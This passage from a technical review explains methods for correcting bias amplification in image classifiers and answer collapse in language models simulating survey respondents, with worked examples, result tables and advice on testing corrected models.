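A single threshold changes the overall rate of an answer. To correct associations, Zhao and colleagues set a separate limit for each activity or object. For example, men's share of the people predicted to be cooking must be within 5 percentage points of their share of the people cooking in the training images. Zhao and colleagues call these limits corpus-level constraints because nobody can check them on a single image.

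The program looks for the labels with the highest total score that satisfy all the limits. Solving that problem directly for thousands of images is hard, so the researchers use Lagrangian relaxation, which turns each limit into an adjustable penalty:

1. Set all penalties to zero.
2. Choose the best label for each image separately, taking the current penalties into account.
3. Raise the penalty for each limit that the labels violate, in proportion to the violation, and lower it (but not below zero) where there is room to spare.
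4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels satisfy every limit, or for at most 100 rounds.

In the training images, 33% of the people cooking were men, so the lower limit is 28%. Suppose the model labels 100 people as cooking and only 16 of them as men, which is 12 too few. With the paper's step size of 0.1, the penalty becomes 1.2. This multiplies the odds of "man" against "woman" by e^1.2, or 3.3, in every image of cooking. The label switches from "woman" to "man" wherever the model had given "woman" less than 3.3 times the probability of "man", and clear cases stay as they were.

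The results on test images were:

| | imSitu, before | imSitu, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Violated limits | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Recognition score | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss in recognition accuracy. But the algorithm stopped with many limits still violated. In the paper's example, men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Even when a limit is met, 5 points of amplification can remain, which helps explain why a matched threshold did better on the COCO average. The method also needs a large batch of cases, and one person's label can depend on who else is in the batch. This dependence may be acceptable for tagging photographs but would be hard to justify to a loan applicant.

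Jia and colleagues extended the idea to probabilities, using a technique called posterior regularisation. They first define the set of all distributions in which men's share of each activity is close enough to the training share. They then find the member of that set closest to the model's own distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λ·φ)

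Here φ records how a label counts towards each limit, and the program sets the strengths λ so that the limits hold. Finally, it selects the most probable label from the new distribution.

On imSitu, the average amplification in the probabilities went from 3.2 points to −0.5, and violations dropped from 109 to 5. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%. The top predictions improved less, keeping about two thirds of their amplification. If the correction doubles the odds of "man" for some activity, an image with odds of 4 to 1 for "woman" moves to 2 to 1, which changes the probabilities but not the top answer. Only images where "woman" led by less than 2 to 1 before the correction switch to "man".

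Moving thresholds, adjusting base rates and imposing either kind of constraint all multiply the odds of an answer by a constant. These methods differ in how the constant is set and in whether it is the same for everyone or separate for each activity. None of them helps the model distinguish cases it confuses, so they mostly exchange one kind of mistake for another. Leino and colleagues showed, by removing weak features, that changing what the model relies on can close a gap and reduce mistakes at the same time.

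### Language models: settings, descriptions and varied prompts

Sampling temperature is the easiest thing to change in a collapsed language model, but raising it does little because the model's probabilities are already so lopsided. In a test by Jang and colleagues on 20 survey questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the total variation distance from the real answers by only 0.015.

Rewording the request for a single answer hardly helps either. Jang and colleagues tried several approaches with GPT-4o, including telling it about its measured bias, showing it 20 well-distributed examples and asking it to reason step by step. The average distance from five simple targets, such as a fair coin, stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 when they asked for a list of 20 answers or for percentages instead.

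The practical remedy is therefore to ask the model to describe the distribution once, then draw from it with an ordinary random number generator. This takes one request instead of hundreds. The results are only as accurate as the model's knowledge of the distribution, which is less reliable for survey questions than for a coin. The method also produces a separate distribution for each question, whereas some simulations need individuals who answer many questions and act on their answers.

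For those uses, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt. Each request keeps the persona and the meaning of the question, but picks at random one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings and one of three positions for the persona. The number of requests stays the same. The table compares average distances from the real answers on 100 Pew questions:

| Model | Fixed prompt | Varied prompts | Described distribution |
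|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

(Two of the open models failed to describe some questions, and Qwen2.5 managed only 82 of the 100.)

Almost any extra variety would bring a collapsed model closer to a divided public, so the researchers checked whether the variety was meaningful. With varied prompts, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the same direction as the real gap on 76% of questions, up from 64%. Changing only spaces and punctuation did not bring this improvement.

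This is good evidence for using varied prompts to estimate totals and group differences, but weaker evidence that the simulated individuals became realistic. If a persona supports a policy when "agree" comes first and opposes it when "agree" comes last, the added variety comes from the order of the answer options rather than from differences between people. The repeated-answer test that Bang and colleagues used would detect this.

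### Fine-tuning on real answers

The most expensive remedy is to train the language model further on answers from the population it should represent. In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues tested how much data this takes and whether it can go wrong.

One measure of variety is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. It is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, so if people split 70–30, it is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives the collision ratio, R. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much (over-dispersion). If the model always gave one answer, R would be 1/0.58 = 1.72, and if it split 50–50, R would be 0.5/0.58 = 0.86. A model that reversed the human split to 30–70 would still have a ratio of 1, so the ratio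 doesn't show whether the model and people favor the same answer.

The researchers took four small assistants and trained them on individual responses to three surveys: the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They used a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, less than 1% of the model's size. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios across questions and demographic groups were:

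| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three of the models gave far too little variety, while Qwen3.5-2B gave about the right amount. With small training sets, Qwen3.5-2B got worse, and its ratio on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before recovering. Beyond about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, all twelve medians were within 10% of 1. With all the data (4.7 million examples for the General Social Survey), they were between 0.99 and 1.02.

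The answers also moved to the right options. The median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. When the comparison included only people whose answers were not used in training, it fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Some of the remaining distance is due to chance, because many of those comparisons included only a handful of people.

However, the researchers tested the model on people left out of training, using questions that were included in it. Their results show that a model can learn how groups answer questions when it has been trained on real answers to them. A pollster who already has thousands of such answers may not need the simulation, and one with a new question needs evidence that the improvement carries over to it. Skobelev and colleagues cite one encouraging study, by Xie and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on 1,000 records made results more realistic on surveys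 left out of training.

A second experiment used human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the structure of two programs was. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models' programs were too varied, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and the two Gemma models' programs were not varied enough, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.64. After fine-tuning, all four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00. The evidence that the Qwen programs were too varied is less reliable than it looks, because the comparison left out programs that Python could not read, which made up 57% of one Qwen model's output and more than 86% of the other's. Fine-tuning also reduced the share of the Gemma models' programs that Python could read, from 94.8% to 91.3% for one model and from 99.0% to 91.5% for the other.

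The paper's theory explains why errors can go either way. If p is the true distribution, C(p) its collision probability and b the average error over many training runs, then the expected ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + |b|² + 2p·b)/C(p)

The variance measures how much the fitted models differ from run to run, and |b|² is the sum of the squared average errors. Both can only raise the ratio. The last term can have either sign.

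Suppose the true split is 70–30, and half the training runs produce a 90–10 model and half a 50–50 model. The average split is correct, but the average collision probability is (0.82 + 0.50)/2 = 0.66, compared with a true value of 0.58, so the expected ratio is 1.14. If every run instead produced a 60–40 model, the ratio would be 0.52/0.58 = 0.90. The same kind of training can therefore leave a model with too little variety or too much.

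Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the difference to 0.1. A model that predicts people's answers almost perfectly must therefore have about the right variety, though the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a model. There is no similar guarantee for preference training, because even its ideal result may differ from the human distribution, however much data there is.

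A developer should measure the ratio before choosing a remedy. Raising the temperature of a model with a ratio of 0.74 would move its outputs further from people's, and training on a few hundred examples can distort a model whose outputs already matched the base rates.

### Checking the corrected model

The developer needs a separate set of labelled cases to test the correction, because a matched threshold reproduces the expected share by construction on the validation cases used to set it. If about 27% of predictions are wrong, as in the loan table after matching, a test set of 1,000 cases measures the overall gap to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a group with only 200 cases, the margin is about 7 points.

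A corrected total can hide new gaps within groups. Suppose the 100 loan applicants form two groups of 50, and scores separate repayers from defaulters equally well in both. After the threshold moves to match the overall base rate, the average result is:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually repay | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Predicted to repay | 36.8 | 33.2 | 70 |
| Repayers who are refused | 7.7 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
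| Defaulters who get a loan | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

Overall amplification is zero, but the model understates repayment in group A and overstates it in group B. Because both groups have the same error rates, the 20-point gap between their repayment rates shrinks to about 7 points in the model's predictions. The lender needs the counts for each group to decide whether this is acceptable under its chosen fairness criterion.

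Association amplification needs a separate check in each direction, since Equalizer reduced it in one direction while raising it in the other for some objects. Wang and Russakovsky also recommend reporting the result for each pair of a group and a label, because an average can hide a few badly amplified pairs. If the correction involved retraining, a single training run is not enough to judge its effect.

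The developer should check calibration again after any correction that changes the probabilities, such as base rate adjustment or posterior regularisation, by repeating the bucket-by-bucket comparison within each group. Each group's error rate still matters when amplification is close to zero, as with the COMPAS scores.

For a language model, the fresh data should include questions and wordings not used in the correction. The evaluator should compare the model's share of each answer with the human share, overall and within groups, and ask the same persona some questions more than once. A fine-tuned model that passes on familiar questions but fails on new ones has learned the answers to those familiar questions without learning to represent the population.
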